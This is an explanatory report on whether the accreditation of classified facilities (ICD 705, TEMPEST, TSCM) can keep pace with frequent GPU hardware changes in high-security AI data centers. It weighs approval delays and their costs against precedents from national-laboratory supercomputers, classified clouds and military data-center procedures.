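# Keeping a High-Security AI Data Center Accredited While Its Hardware Changes

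## Accredited facilities and AI clusters: the basic facts

Accreditation is a formal decision that a physical space may hold or process protected information. An official approves the space after inspecting it and reviewing the documents that describe it. In the United States, the best-known accredited spaces are sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms, suites and sometimes whole buildings where intelligence agencies and their contractors handle certain intelligence information. A data center can be a SCIF, but accreditation suits an AI data center poorly because its operators keep adding, replacing and recabling the equipment that the documents describe.

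Suppose a hall was accredited a year ago and runs several hundred racks of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. When one more rack arrives, of a newer model, several questions must be settled before anyone switches it on, and no single official answers all of them. Does the hall's paperwork, which describes last year's equipment, need an update, and does anyone outside have to approve the update? Does the new rack leak radio signals differently from the old ones? Will any of its cables leave the hall? Will its cooling loop need a new pipe through a wall that was intact when the inspector saw it? Does the separate approval for the hall's computer system cover this model? Should someone search the rack, since it has passed through several warehouses and could contain something its maker did not put there?

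### Who accredits, and under which documents

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set the governing rule in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). Under the directive, agencies may process, store, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information only in an accredited sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which must be accredited before its first use. The head of each agency has the power to accredit and may delegate it to one named accrediting official, who may in turn delegate the decision on particular facilities.

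Three further documents give the details of the rule. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICS 705-1, sets requirements for features such as walls, alarms and entry control. ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010), or ICS 705-2, covers how officials grant, renew and end accreditation, and when one agency must accept another's. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), which most people in the field call the Tech Spec, gives the working detail, down to the number of layers of wallboard.

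At the end of the accreditation process, the accrediting official signs a letter. Under the 2010 text of ICS 705-2, the letter contains the SCIF's identity and type, its acoustic requirements, the effective date, a statement that it meets the standards, and any waivers. The list has no item for the computers inside. Hardware is covered in the supporting file, mainly in the Fixed Facility Checklist, which records the SCIF's construction, alarms, telecommunications and equipment. Adding a rack can therefore make the supporting file inaccurate even though the letter doesn't change.

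ODNI called accreditation "the beginning of a life-cycle process of continuous monitoring and evaluation". Once the facility is running, a SCIF security officer writes the operating procedures, inspects the space every year, and tells the accrediting official about changes that affect security. The accrediting official or a deputy revisits the facility at least every five years. Since March 2022, an accreditation must also carry an expiry date where one applies, tied to the expected end of the contract, according to *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, a summary by Adamo Security, which builds such facilities.

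When a facility cannot meet a standard in the usual way, the accrediting official may approve a "mitigation", a different, verifiable method that gives at least equal protection. A facility that falls short of a standard even with mitigations needs a waiver from the agency head or a senior delegate. ODNI bars the accrediting official from being that delegate. Agencies are required to accept each other's SCIFs only if those SCIFs have no waivers, which matters if several agencies hope to share one expensive cluster.

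The accreditation standard is changing along with the hardware. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) reports that in January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered every SCIF in the country to meet the ICD 705 requirements by the end of 2028. On May 4, 2026, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the compliance plans that contractors had been preparing for that deadline, according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), an account by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. Version 1.5.1 of the Tech Spec still applies, but a revision is coming, and the center has warned that currently accredited facilities will not be exempt from it.

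### Four approvals for one hall

The word "accreditation" is ambiguous. ODNI (2008) defined it in a glossary as a certification that could apply to a facility, a designated area or an information system. Two people can therefore refer correctly to the same hall's accreditation but mean different decisions by different officials. It is clearer to use the word only for the space.

The computer system needs an authorization to operate, which the authorizing official grants. (The authorizing official and the accrediting official are both abbreviated AO.) A briefing on secure facilities from the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME) gives the usual order of events. The site security manager, who runs security for the building project, sends checklists and floor plans to the accrediting official. The accrediting official often passes the part about emanations to a specialist, waits for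 a satisfactory answer, reviews the rest, and grants interim or final accreditation. Staff may install and configure classified servers and networks only after that, and each system goes to its own authority for approval. An interim accreditation can let equipment in sooner.

That sequence suits a building whose equipment is all installed at once. When a rack arrives later, the room and the system are both already approved, and someone has to work out whether the change affects one, both or neither. Under NSPM-12, a presidential memorandum on national security systems, the National Security Agency can also direct an agency to act immediately on such a system, even one that a contractor runs, according to the National Law Review. Such a directive could bring new network equipment into a hall on short notice, regardless of the accrediting official's schedule.

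Unintended emanations are a separate discipline. TEMPEST is the US program and set of standards for preventing equipment from leaking information through electromagnetic or other signals. Processors and cables emit faint signals as they work, and someone with a good enough receiver may recover some of the data passing through them. A government specialist, the certified TEMPEST technical authority, reviews the plans for any construction or renovation and determines which countermeasures the facility needs, typically shielding foil, special doors and power filters. TEMPEST also covers the layout of the space and the position of equipment, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) points out. This ought to concern an operator who moves racks, because the shielding in the walls doesn't move with them.

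ODNI advises planning radio shielding into the original construction, because adding it later costs significantly more. So the specialist has to assess a hall partly for hardware that nobody has designed yet.

The remaining approval concerns cables between buildings. A protected distribution system is physically protected and inspected cabling that carries sensitive traffic outside an accredited space. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires one wherever unencrypted cables carry sensitive compartmented information from one SCIF to another, and the accrediting official must approve it. That requirement doesn't cover encrypted links, but the encryption must then keep up with a training cluster's traffic.

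Searches for hidden listening or recording devices, known as technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM), can delay an approval, although they are not approvals themselves. The accrediting official may require a search of a new SCIF or of an existing one after a significant renovation. Only teams that the US government runs or sponsors may carry out the search.

### The parts of a cluster

An AI cluster is a large set of processors that work together on the same job. Its basic part is the GPU (graphics processing unit) or a similar chip, often called an accelerator. A few GPUs sit in a tray, a flat metal drawer that also holds ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A technician can slide a tray out and replace it. Trays stack in a rack, a cabinet somewhat taller than a person. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, announced in 2024, puts 72 GPUs in one rack.

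Two networks connect the GPUs. Inside the rack, short and very fast links, usually copper, let the GPUs behave almost like a single machine. Between racks, data passes through switches and over optical fiber, with a small transceiver at each end that converts electrical signals to light and back. Fiber has a security advantage because light in glass gives off practically no radio signal, although the electronics at either end still radiate. Holland & Knight count fiber optics among the usual TEMPEST measures.

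Racks this dense draw about a hundred kilowatts each, more than air cooling can comfortably handle. Pumps therefore push liquid over the chips, and a distribution unit transfers the heat to the building's water. Installing a new generation of hardware can thus require work on the building itself, including new pipes and heavier power feeds.

SCIF rules cover some of these parts even when they hold no secrets. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires the Fixed Facility Checklist to record whether environmental controls, power controls and backup power are inside the SCIF, and to identify every outside connection to such systems, including remote monitoring. A cooling unit that reports its temperature to the manufacturer therefore matters for accreditation. Cables should enter through a single opening as far as possible, and staff must account for each one from that point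 on and label it with its exact use. They must also uncouple unused fiber at the interface, cap it and mark it.

Those cable rules are in a chapter largely about telephones and unclassified networks. On a plain reading, they apply from the point of entry, so they cover links to the next hall but not the many thousands of optical links that start and end inside an AI hall. Much of the Tech Spec is similarly focused on doors, conversations and telephones, and the accrediting official has to decide how it applies to a room with few people and many machines.

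### Why AI companies take an interest

AI companies generally most want to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, rather than intelligence material. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it.

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND, a US research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights. Each level is defined by the attackers it could stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who take easy opportunities. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 adds the routine operations of leading state agencies. Level 5, or SL5, should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker at this level as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years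 ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

An attacker like that does not have to come in over the network. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who worked on the RAND report, lists leaked emanations, planted portable devices and direct physical access to machines alongside software exploits as ways to attack an AI system. The SCIF rules are designed to guard a room against such physical methods, and few other public rulebooks go into comparable detail, so ICD 705 was a natural choice for people planning for SL5.

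In a preliminary March 2026 draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, Thiergart and colleagues openly base their physical requirements on a subset of ICD 705. They give the accrediting official's role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, though neither necessarily endorses the whole draft.

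The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommended new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead the work, together with industry. The recommendation appears under a heading about military and intelligence use, and does not by itself cover the data centers where companies train and run commercial models.

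### Whom the rules bind

ICD 705 binds the intelligence agencies and every sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) they accredit, including those that contractors own. Fisher puts the number of secure areas in the private sector at more than ten thousand, though that figure also includes the more common rooms for ordinary defense secrets, which have less demanding requirements. A company that wants a SCIF must have an accrediting official's sponsorship before it starts planning, which in practice means having classified work to do.

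An AI cluster that processes sensitive compartmented information for an agency must therefore be in an accredited SCIF, whoever owns the chips. A company's own training cluster, which holds unclassified weights, doesn't need accreditation, and the company couldn't get it without a sponsor. The company could choose to build to the same standard and have its own security officer sign the approval, as the SL5 draft proposes. Decisions about a new rack would then be much faster, but no outside official would have the power to refuse.

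It is unclear whether any frontier developer has accredited space for its main clusters. Nevo judged in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. But that is a higher standard than accreditation, and an accredited SCIF could still fail to meet it.

There are roughly three views on how well accreditation fits AI hardware. Some people think accreditation is too slow for the hardware. Others think that classified computing centers already replace their machines under the existing rules, and that AI is no different. A third group thinks AI data centers need their own standard, with more of the protection built into the chip so that less depends on the room. Which view is right depends on which hardware changes reopen an approval, how often clusters change, whether anyone can inspect and re-test that much equipment,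 and what it costs each year to stay accredited.

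## The case that accreditation is too slow for AI hardware

The case that accreditation is too slow for AI hardware has to be pieced together from the rules and from short remarks by officials and contractors, because nobody seems to have argued it at length. Most of those officials and contractors were complaining about how long it takes to open a new facility. The argument is that an accrediting official approves a room in a documented state, so changing the room can require another approval. There are few such officials, and they work case by case, so the chips get older during the wait.

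### Why approvals are slow

A Marine Corps unit that wants a SCIF sends its checklists, blueprints and construction security plan to a regional Navy security office, which forwards them to the Navy's central security office. The central office sends copies to the Marine Corps for its agreement and the full package to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which accredits the Defense Department's SCIFs. The U.S. Marine Corps' *USMC Intelligence Community Directive 705 Facility Pre-Construction and Accreditation Process* (2023) requires the unit to supply an updated Fixed Facility Checklist, a TEMPEST checklist and photographs of the construction for the final inspection. Renovating an existing SCIF also starts with sending a construction security plan to the regional office. Running a new cooling pipe through a wall might count as a renovation, though adding a rack may not.

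The officials at the end of this chain have large caseloads and usually want to visit the site, according to Adamo Security. They rarely have time to read hundreds of pages of plans, so they ask questions by email, and the answers come back slowly. They also change jobs, and a new official may reject something the last one accepted.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, heard similar complaints when it gathered data from 105 organizations for its *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025). Only 43% of contractors reported that DIA had applied its requirements similarly across their last few new SCIFs. One contractor submitted the same documents as another site and waited three times as long, because its regional office wanted different evidence. MITRE also found contractors putting off facility upgrades to avoid the risk of another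 inspection. If operators of AI clusters do the same, accreditation will stop them from installing some hardware at all, which figures for waiting times don't measure.

According to *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, a legislative proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, the government approves commercial classified facilities for individual customers and contracts, which adds cost and delay. A facility with several customers may therefore need several approvals.

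The last part of the argument is that the hardware ages quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that in May 2026 the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies were struggling to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks because they didn't have enough of the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips those versions needed. Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, so a facility that waits 18 months for approval could open with hardware a generation behind.

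The story is weaker evidence against accreditation than it looks. The agencies were short of chips mainly because they hadn't budgeted for buildings with enough power and liquid cooling. Companies can't quickly convert commercial data centers to classified work, but accreditation is at most one of the reasons. Older hardware also keeps some of its value. Anthropic's Mythos model ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation.

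Officials at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, come closest to making the whole argument. The unit's director, Owen West, wrote in August 2026 that too much promising technology dies in an endless cycle of clearances, authorizations and budgeting, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU tries to transition tech to the frontlines faster*. Sarah Pearson, who leads the unit's new program to fix this, appears to be the source of a remark in Briefly's *The missing key for defense innovation?*, an aggregator's summary, that an AI company's "model is already obsolete" if the process takes 18 months. She was talking about security clearances for start-ups, and a GPU probably ages more slowly than a model, but the same reasoning applies to accrediting hardware.

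### How long facilities wait

The government publishes average waits for people's security clearances, and ClearanceJobs reported that the average for Top Secret was 243 days in 2026. The government doesn't seem to publish similar figures for SCIFs, and MITRE recommended that DIA start publishing them for each of its regions.

Contractors told MITRE in interviews that they waited from several months to over a year for SCIF accreditation, even for fairly standard facilities. In MITRE's questionnaire, 47% said that a first accreditation took four months longer than in fiscal year 2021. DIA took over accreditation from the armed services early in 2021, and MITRE wants the services to lend DIA staff until it clears its backlog. The size of that backlog isn't public.

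Two other estimates are near the top of MITRE's range. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), a Holland & Knight note for clients, puts accreditation at 12 to 18 months, and possibly longer as demand rises under the new rules. Christopher Stolkey, an industry representative, gave the same range at a meeting of the committee that advises the government on contractors' security (National Archives, *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026*, 2026). Neither source gave data, and both may have been repeating the same rule of thumb.

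At that meeting, Jeffrey Spinnanger, a Defense Department official, estimated that a contractor could need much longer, 48 months, to get from a defined government requirement to working with sensitive compartmented information, and called that unacceptable. The estimate includes the company's own clearance, the room and the computer systems. Fifteen companies told MITRE that getting a system approved for such information took 6.67 months on average, and as long as 36 months.

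All these figures are for new facilities, new systems or new contractors. Adding a rack to an accredited hall is a much smaller request, and the time needed to re-accredit a room is probably a closer comparison. Adamo Security's *The ICD 705 de-accreditation process and how the facility can be re-accredited* puts that time at two months on average, and sometimes only days. The estimate is for rooms that lost their accreditation less than a year earlier, typically because a contract ended, and whose records are still on file. It may also be out of date, because Adamo describes re-accrediting some rooms under the older standards they were built to. ODNI's January 2025 memo ended that option, according to *Concept to Clearance*, a slide deck from the engineering firm AECOM (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026).

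The other figure is for co-use agreements, which let a second program work in an existing SCIF. Four companies told MITRE that these took ten weeks on average to approve, and the longest reported wait was 52 weeks. One program grew tired of waiting and set out to build a new server room, with its own ventilation and power, in a building that already had a suitable accredited space.

Both figures are for rooms the government has already inspected, though neither is for new hardware. So two or three months is a better guess than 12 to 18 months for a hardware change that needs outside approval, but some changes would take far longer.

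No public figures seem to exist for how long facilities wait for a certified TEMPEST technical authority or a TSCM team. Demand for the TEMPEST specialists is probably growing. Stolkey complained that a TEMPEST risk assessment tool the government was developing seemed to be heading toward rating everything as high risk, and that companies faced tearing out walls to comply. Stolkey also said that timelines had become harder to meet because government staff had left.

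The nearest official staffing numbers are for a different agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors' security more generally. It had just over 470 industrial security staff in fiscal year 2025 and carried out more than 4,600 security reviews, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. It had set up a center partly to take work off its regional officials, but all 12 focus groups GAO held with regional staff brought up the center's own lack of staff. Inspectors seem scarce in this field, but an operator can't use these numbers to predict how long DIA will take.

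### What a delay costs

If hardware is useful for *L* months and sits idle for *d* months awaiting approval, the owner loses *d/L* of its useful life. A three-month wait uses up 10% of a 30-month life, or 5% of a 60-month life. If the owner writes off $1 billion of hardware evenly over its life, each month of waiting costs about $33 million in the first case and $17 million in the second. Real lifetimes depend on how often operators replace their clusters, so 30 and 60 months are only examples.

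| Wait | Loss on $1 billion, 30-month life | Loss on $1 billion, 60-month life |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $67 million (6.7%) | $33 million (3.3%) |
| 3 months | $100 million (10%) | $50 million (5%) |
| 12 months | $400 million (40%) | $200 million (20%) |
| 18 months | $600 million (60%) | $300 million (30%) |

The case depends heavily on which waiting time is right, because a two-month accreditation is an annoying expense, while an 18-month one could use up most of the hardware's life.

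Writing the hardware off evenly probably understates the loss, because a chip is most valuable when it is new. If the value of a month's use instead falls in a straight line from delivery to zero at the end of the hardware's life, a wait of *d* months in a life of *L* months loses 2*d/L* − (*d/L*)² of the total value. For a three-month wait and a 30-month life, the loss is 19%, compared with 10% when the hardware is written off evenly.

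On the other hand, the operator might be able to run the hardware three months longer than planned. That could recover most of the loss if the operator would otherwise have retired the hardware because it was wearing out. It helps much less if the operator would have retired it because better hardware was available, since the operator then trades three months of new hardware for three months of old.

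### Ways to lose less

The formula gives the loss on hardware that sits idle for the whole approval, and a sensible operator can usually avoid some of that.

In many cases only the new hardware needs to wait for approval. An operator who adds $100 million of racks to a $1 billion cluster can keep the existing cluster running. If the new racks have a 30-month life and wait three months, the operator loses $10 million. If the existing cluster also had to stop for those three months, the loss would be about $110 million.

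When new racks replace old ones, the loss from waiting for approval depends on whether the hall has enough spare power, cooling and floor space for both. If it does, the old racks can run until the approval comes, and the operator loses only the difference in performance between old and new. If it doesn't, the old racks have to come out first, and nothing useful runs in their place until the new ones are approved.

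Approval can also run alongside installation. Suppose the racks take two months to install and test. If a three-month approval starts on the day they arrive, it adds only one month of delay, and the share of a 30-month life lost to approval falls from 10% to 3.3%. For a 12-month approval, the same overlap reduces the loss only from 40% to 33%.

If approval takes a long time, the operator has to start the process before the hardware arrives. Adamo Security advises builders to contact the accrediting official as early as possible, and an operator could do the same with a planned delivery. If the operator submits the plans nine months ahead, a 12-month approval has three months left on delivery day, and two of those overlap with installation. This works only if the operator knows nine months ahead exactly which hardware is coming. Part of the approval may also have to wait for the equipment,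 because an official can study drawings of a rack early but can't test the rack until it is built. Brown and colleagues list testing, the installation of IT equipment and the final Fixed Facility Checklist under interim accreditation, before the final review.

The approvals of the room and the computer system, which normally come one after the other, could overlap too. Suppose a hardware change needs three months for the room and MITRE's average of 6.67 months for the system. Running both approvals at once would cut the time they take from 32% of a 30-month hardware life to 22%, because the room's approval would finish before the system's. Spinnanger blamed the sequence for much of the delay that contractors face.

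Staged delivery doesn't reduce the total loss if each batch needs its own approval. Suppose $1 billion of hardware arrives in ten monthly batches of $100 million, and each approval takes three months. Every batch loses 10% of a 30-month life, so the total loss is still $100 million. The operator has less hardware waiting for approval at any one time, about $300 million worth instead of $1 billion, but must send an overworked official ten requests instead of one.

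Staging the deliveries saves money when one approval covers all the identical batches. The first batch then waits three months, the second waits two months, and the third waits one month. The other seven can start as soon as they are installed. The total loss is $20 million. The accrediting official would have to agree to treat the deliveries as a single change, and the operator should get that agreement in writing in case a new official takes over partway through.

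Combining these methods can make the cost quite small. If $100 million of new racks with a 30-month life need a three-month approval that overlaps with two months of installation, the operator loses about $3.3 million, or 0.3% of the value of a $1.1 billion cluster. The worst case is a complete replacement in a hall with no spare power, where approval takes a year because of the new pipes and power feeds. Even with two months of overlap, the operator would lose about $333 million on $1 billion of hardware with the same life. An operator in that position has a good reason to plan far ahead or keep the old hardware.

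The government is also trying to shorten the waits, but mostly for people who need somewhere to read and discuss classified information. Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) explained in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* that the Defense Department announced about 50 mobile SCIFs in September 2026, partly because the time and money needed for fixed facilities were keeping companies out of classified work. These mobile SCIFs are of little use to a data center operator with several hundred racks.

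A change that took effect in January 2026 may be more relevant. It lets contractors who follow the right procedures get permission to approve their own open storage areas, rooms where they may keep classified material outside a safe. Stolkey said early reports were very positive. A similar arrangement for routine hardware changes could nearly eliminate the wait, but the existing one doesn't cover SCIFs.

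## The case that classified computing already copes with hardware change

The opposing view is that accreditation covers the walls, doors, alarms and shielding that an inspector saw. The accreditation letter doesn't list the computers inside, so a new machine goes through routine configuration control, in which one person proposes the change, another checks it, and staff update the drawings. Governments have run large classified computers for decades and replaced them many times. If AI hardware is no different, the waits of a year or more apply only to new rooms, and an operator who already has an accredited room can expect to wait days or weeks.

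This is easier to test than the argument about slow approvals, because the machines exist and their owners have published many of the dates.

### Supercomputers that moved to classified work

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of three US nuclear-weapons laboratories, has started several supercomputers on an unclassified network and later moved them to a classified one. IBM delivered Livermore's 96-rack Sequoia in early 2012. For about a year, researchers used it to simulate laser fusion and the human heart while they and IBM worked out the bugs, according to Johnston's *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* (2013). By April 2013, Sequoia did only weapons work. Livermore shut it down on January 31, 2020, and took it apart to make room for the El Capitan supercomputer, according to HPCwire's *Sequoia Decommissioned, Making Room for El Capitan* (2020).

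El Capitan is much more like an AI cluster. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Description of Facilities and Resources* lists 43,808 AMD accelerators, each combining a GPU and an ordinary processor. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) gives the timetable. The computing hardware arrived between March and May 2024, and its manufacturer, HPE, installed it. Administrators got access in June, and the first users followed on an unclassified network. Livermore formally accepted the machine in October and moved it to the classified network in March 2025. Three months before the move, officials had said it would happen in mid-March (Salem, *Wrap up*, 2024), so they must have found the approvals fairly predictable.

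Livermore also had to certify that El Capitan was ready for the move. The criteria included complete delivery, formal acceptance, working system software, finished benchmarks and at least three unclassified applications running on the machine. None of these concerns the room, as one would expect if the room's approval carried over, but this was an engineering milestone, not a security approval. Livermore doesn't seem to have published when the system was authorized for classified work or whether the room was inspected again.

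Los Alamos did much the same with Venado, which has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips and opened in April 2024. The laboratory moved it to a classified network in 2025 and by August was running OpenAI's o3 model there (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Mark Chadwick, a senior official at the laboratory, said the move had always been the plan but "happened quickly" because AI was advancing so fast (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science*, 2025).

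| Machine | Size | Delivery | Classified work | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | 96 racks | Early 2012 | April 2013 | About 15 months |
| El Capitan | 43,808 accelerators | March to May 2024 | March 2025 | About 10 months |
| Venado | 2,560 accelerators | Early 2024 | 2025 | Roughly a year |

The machines did useful unclassified work during the ten-to-fifteen-month wait, some of which the laboratories needed anyway to find faults. An AI operator could likewise run less sensitive jobs on new racks until the approval arrives, which would avoid most of the loss from a delay. The operator would need a separate network for those racks, and would have to consider what an attacker could plant on them before they move to the high-security network, because many more people will have logged in to a machine after a year on an open network than to one straight from the factory.

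Los Alamos National Laboratory says its next weapons supercomputer, Mission, will run only in classified space, so it apparently won't have an open period. Mission is due to replace the current machine, Crossroads, in 2027.

### One hall, many machines

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's main computer hall has outlasted several generations of hardware. In 2012 it had 48,000 square feet of floor and 30 megawatts of power for machines, according to the laboratory's *Terascale Simulation Facility*. The laboratory had just installed a liquid-cooling loop for the Sequoia supercomputer that could remove up to 9.6 megawatts of heat. By March 2025 the hall had 85 megawatts of power, and its cooling capacity had roughly quadrupled.

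The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, finished modernizing Livermore's facilities in June 2022 (Cooper, *NNSA Completes Exascale Computing Facility Modernization Project at LLNL*, 2022). That was 21 months before El Capitan's first hardware arrived. Because Livermore did the building work first, the new hardware didn't sit idle waiting for pipes and power feeds. Livermore also kept its previous flagship, Sierra, in service. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LC systems summary* lists both machines on the classified network.

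New pipes and power feeds change the shell, though, so they don't fully fit the idea that only the contents change. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory evidently got the work approved, but the approval time isn't public. The lab's own history of three decades of supercomputing mentions years of "unnerving technical, fiscal, facility, and procedural challenges".

The physical installation can be very quick. Los Alamos has used its Strategic Computing Complex since the early 2000s, when Q became the first machine there, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing Platforms*. The laboratory reported that in June 2023, trucks brought all the hardware for a newer machine, Crossroads, to the same building in about two weeks, HPE connected it to power and cooling a few days later, and the fiber links to the laboratory's network came next.

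Sandia National Laboratories' Red Storm supercomputer is a rare example of an existing machine that received a large upgrade. In 2008 Sandia raised its capacity to 280 teraflops, enough to keep it useful for another four to five years, according to the lab's *National Security Computing Center open for business*. Red Storm did classified work for the Missile Defense Agency that same year. It isn't public whether the upgrade needed a new approval.

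### The laboratories' own rules

The weapons laboratories follow Department of Energy rules, which makes them a weaker precedent for a SCIF. Under the department's *Physical Protection Program* (2021), the ICD 705 specifications apply to its SCIFs, while other classified material goes in controlled areas, vaults or vault-type rooms. An older headquarters guide, *Establishing, Maintaining, and Deactivating Limited Areas and Vault-Type Rooms*, describes a vault-type room as having combination-locked doors and an alarm that detects movement inside or a breach of the walls, floor or ceiling. Such rooms typically hold material up to Secret/Restricted Data, a category for nuclear weapons information. The laboratories don't seem to say publicly which kind of room each supercomputer is in.

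A federal official with delegated authority must approve each site's security plan. If a site can't meet a requirement, it needs a risk assessment or similar analysis and must consult headquarters, which has 45 business days to respond. That is about nine weeks, close to the two or three months that seems the best guess for a hardware change needing outside approval under ICD 705.

A new machine may also need the federal official's approval. In a passage mostly about phones and other portable devices, the department allows only that official to authorize government-owned "information technology systems" in secure areas, after a documented risk analysis with input from TSCM and cybersecurity specialists. Read literally, this covers a supercomputer, which would mean that the laboratories still need outside approval but have learned to get it on time.

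### Classified clouds

Commercial clouds are a better match for AI clusters because their operators replace servers all the time. ICD 705 also applies wherever they handle sensitive compartmented information. In 2014, Amazon opened a cloud region for top-secret work that was cut off from the public internet. It added a region for secret work in 2017 and a second top-secret region in 2021. Few servers last 12 years, so Amazon has almost certainly replaced most of the 2014 hardware while agencies kept using the region. If so, that is strong evidence that accreditation can survive continual change. But neither Amazon nor the agencies seem to have published how many changes went to an accrediting official, or how long the official took to respond.

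The planned expansion is far larger. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government. Construction is due to start in 2026 and will add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across Amazon's top-secret, secret and GovCloud regions. GovCloud is mainly for sensitive but unclassified work, so only part of the new capacity will be in classified space.

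In 2026 the White House also approved $9 billion to help the spy agencies catch up on AI. Their shortage of Grace Blackwell chips shows that classified computing hadn't coped well with this hardware change, even if accreditation was only a small part of the problem, since an accredited room also needs enough cooling for the racks.

### How a military data center approves a new rack

Published military instructions give a clearer picture of the paperwork. The data center at Scott Air Force Base in Illinois holds unclassified and secret systems belonging to several organizations, and overloads had put its cooling and generators at risk. The U.S. Air Force's *Management of the Scott AFB Data Center* (2018) sets out what an organization must do to add or change equipment:

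1. The organization files a request in an Air Force planning system and should attach drawings of the proposed rack.
2. Specialists in emission security, the Air Force's equivalent of TEMPEST, approve the request before it goes any further. The quality assurance office also gets notice.
3. A board with members from seven organizations votes on the request. The base's communications squadron chairs it.
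4. The organization gives the approved paperwork to the data center manager and agrees on a delivery date. The manager checks the equipment at the loading dock, and unapproved equipment can't come in.
5. After installation, quality inspectors go through a checklist. Nobody may turn on the power until the equipment passes.
6. The organization supplies an updated rack drawing within 14 days of a refresh. The manager keeps the floor plan current, along with a database of each device's power use, heat and weight.

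The board must review requests at least "bi-monthly", which could mean twice a month or once every two months. The emission-security approval has no deadline, so the process might take a few weeks or a few months. Emergency repairs and replacements of essential equipment are exempt, which suggests that a technician can swap a failed part without waiting for the board.

The Air Force's 480th Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Wing has a faster process. *Mission System Data Center Infrastructure Management* (U.S. Air Force, 2025) requires staff to submit project plans and network service forms for every installation, move or removal. A local board approves or rejects the change within 10 days of the request. The data center manager chairs the board, which also includes the manager for the whole wing, a government representative from the site and the leaders of the project requesting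 the change. The local manager supervises the installation and withholds power and network connections until the equipment passes inspection. Inspectors check, among other things, that the equipment matches the approved forms, the cables and labels follow the wing's standards, and the rack drawings are up to date.

The manager must also walk through the data center every working day and audit its records at least once a year. If an AI operator kept records this well, they would stay close to the facility's actual state.

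A 10-day decision would cost very little. If $1 billion of hardware with a 30-month life sat idle for those 10 days, the owner would lose about $11 million, compared with $67 million for a two-month wait. The loss could be zero, because the board can decide before the equipment arrives.

Neither the Scott base nor the wing gives an accrediting official a role in these procedures. This supports the view that accreditation belongs to the shell, especially at the wing, where the work is intelligence and some of the rooms are probably SCIFs. But both boards exist mainly to stop new equipment from overloading the power and cooling. The Scott board also enforces requirements for emission security and authorizations to operate, while the wing's inspection checklist doesn't cover emanations. A change to a SCIF could still require a separate report to the accrediting official under other rules, and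 the 10 days wouldn't include that time.

These procedures also suit equipment much smaller than AI racks. A standard Scott rack has four power circuits and can draw about 16 kilowatts while keeping its backup supply, compared with about 100 kilowatts for a modern AI rack. The recommended floor limit is 1,000 pounds, about a third of the weight of a GB200 NVL72 rack. A board that meets to consider a few cabinets might struggle with several hundred racks, although it could approve identical ones together.

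### Where the comparison weakens

The laboratories have experience with classified computing on the scale of a single AI hall. El Capitan's accelerators would fill about 608 racks at 72 to a rack, as many as a large AI hall might have. Livermore's 85 megawatts could supply 850 racks at 100 kilowatts each, or about 61,000 GPUs, if all the power went to the racks.

Classified computing programs have no experience with a whole AI campus. xAI's cluster in Memphis had about 200,000 GPUs in 2025, more than four times as many as El Capitan, and a one-gigawatt site could hold about 720,000. Amazon plans to build 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for the government, about 15 times the capacity of Livermore's computer hall. Venado, which runs OpenAI's model, is far smaller than any of these sites.

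A more serious difference is that operators of AI clusters often add racks and recable networks while the existing racks are in use, and they replace hardware more frequently than laboratories do. Livermore accepted El Capitan once, as a complete system, and kept Sequoia on classified work for almost seven years. A laboratory can plan one large approval years ahead, but an AI operator may need many smaller ones at short notice.

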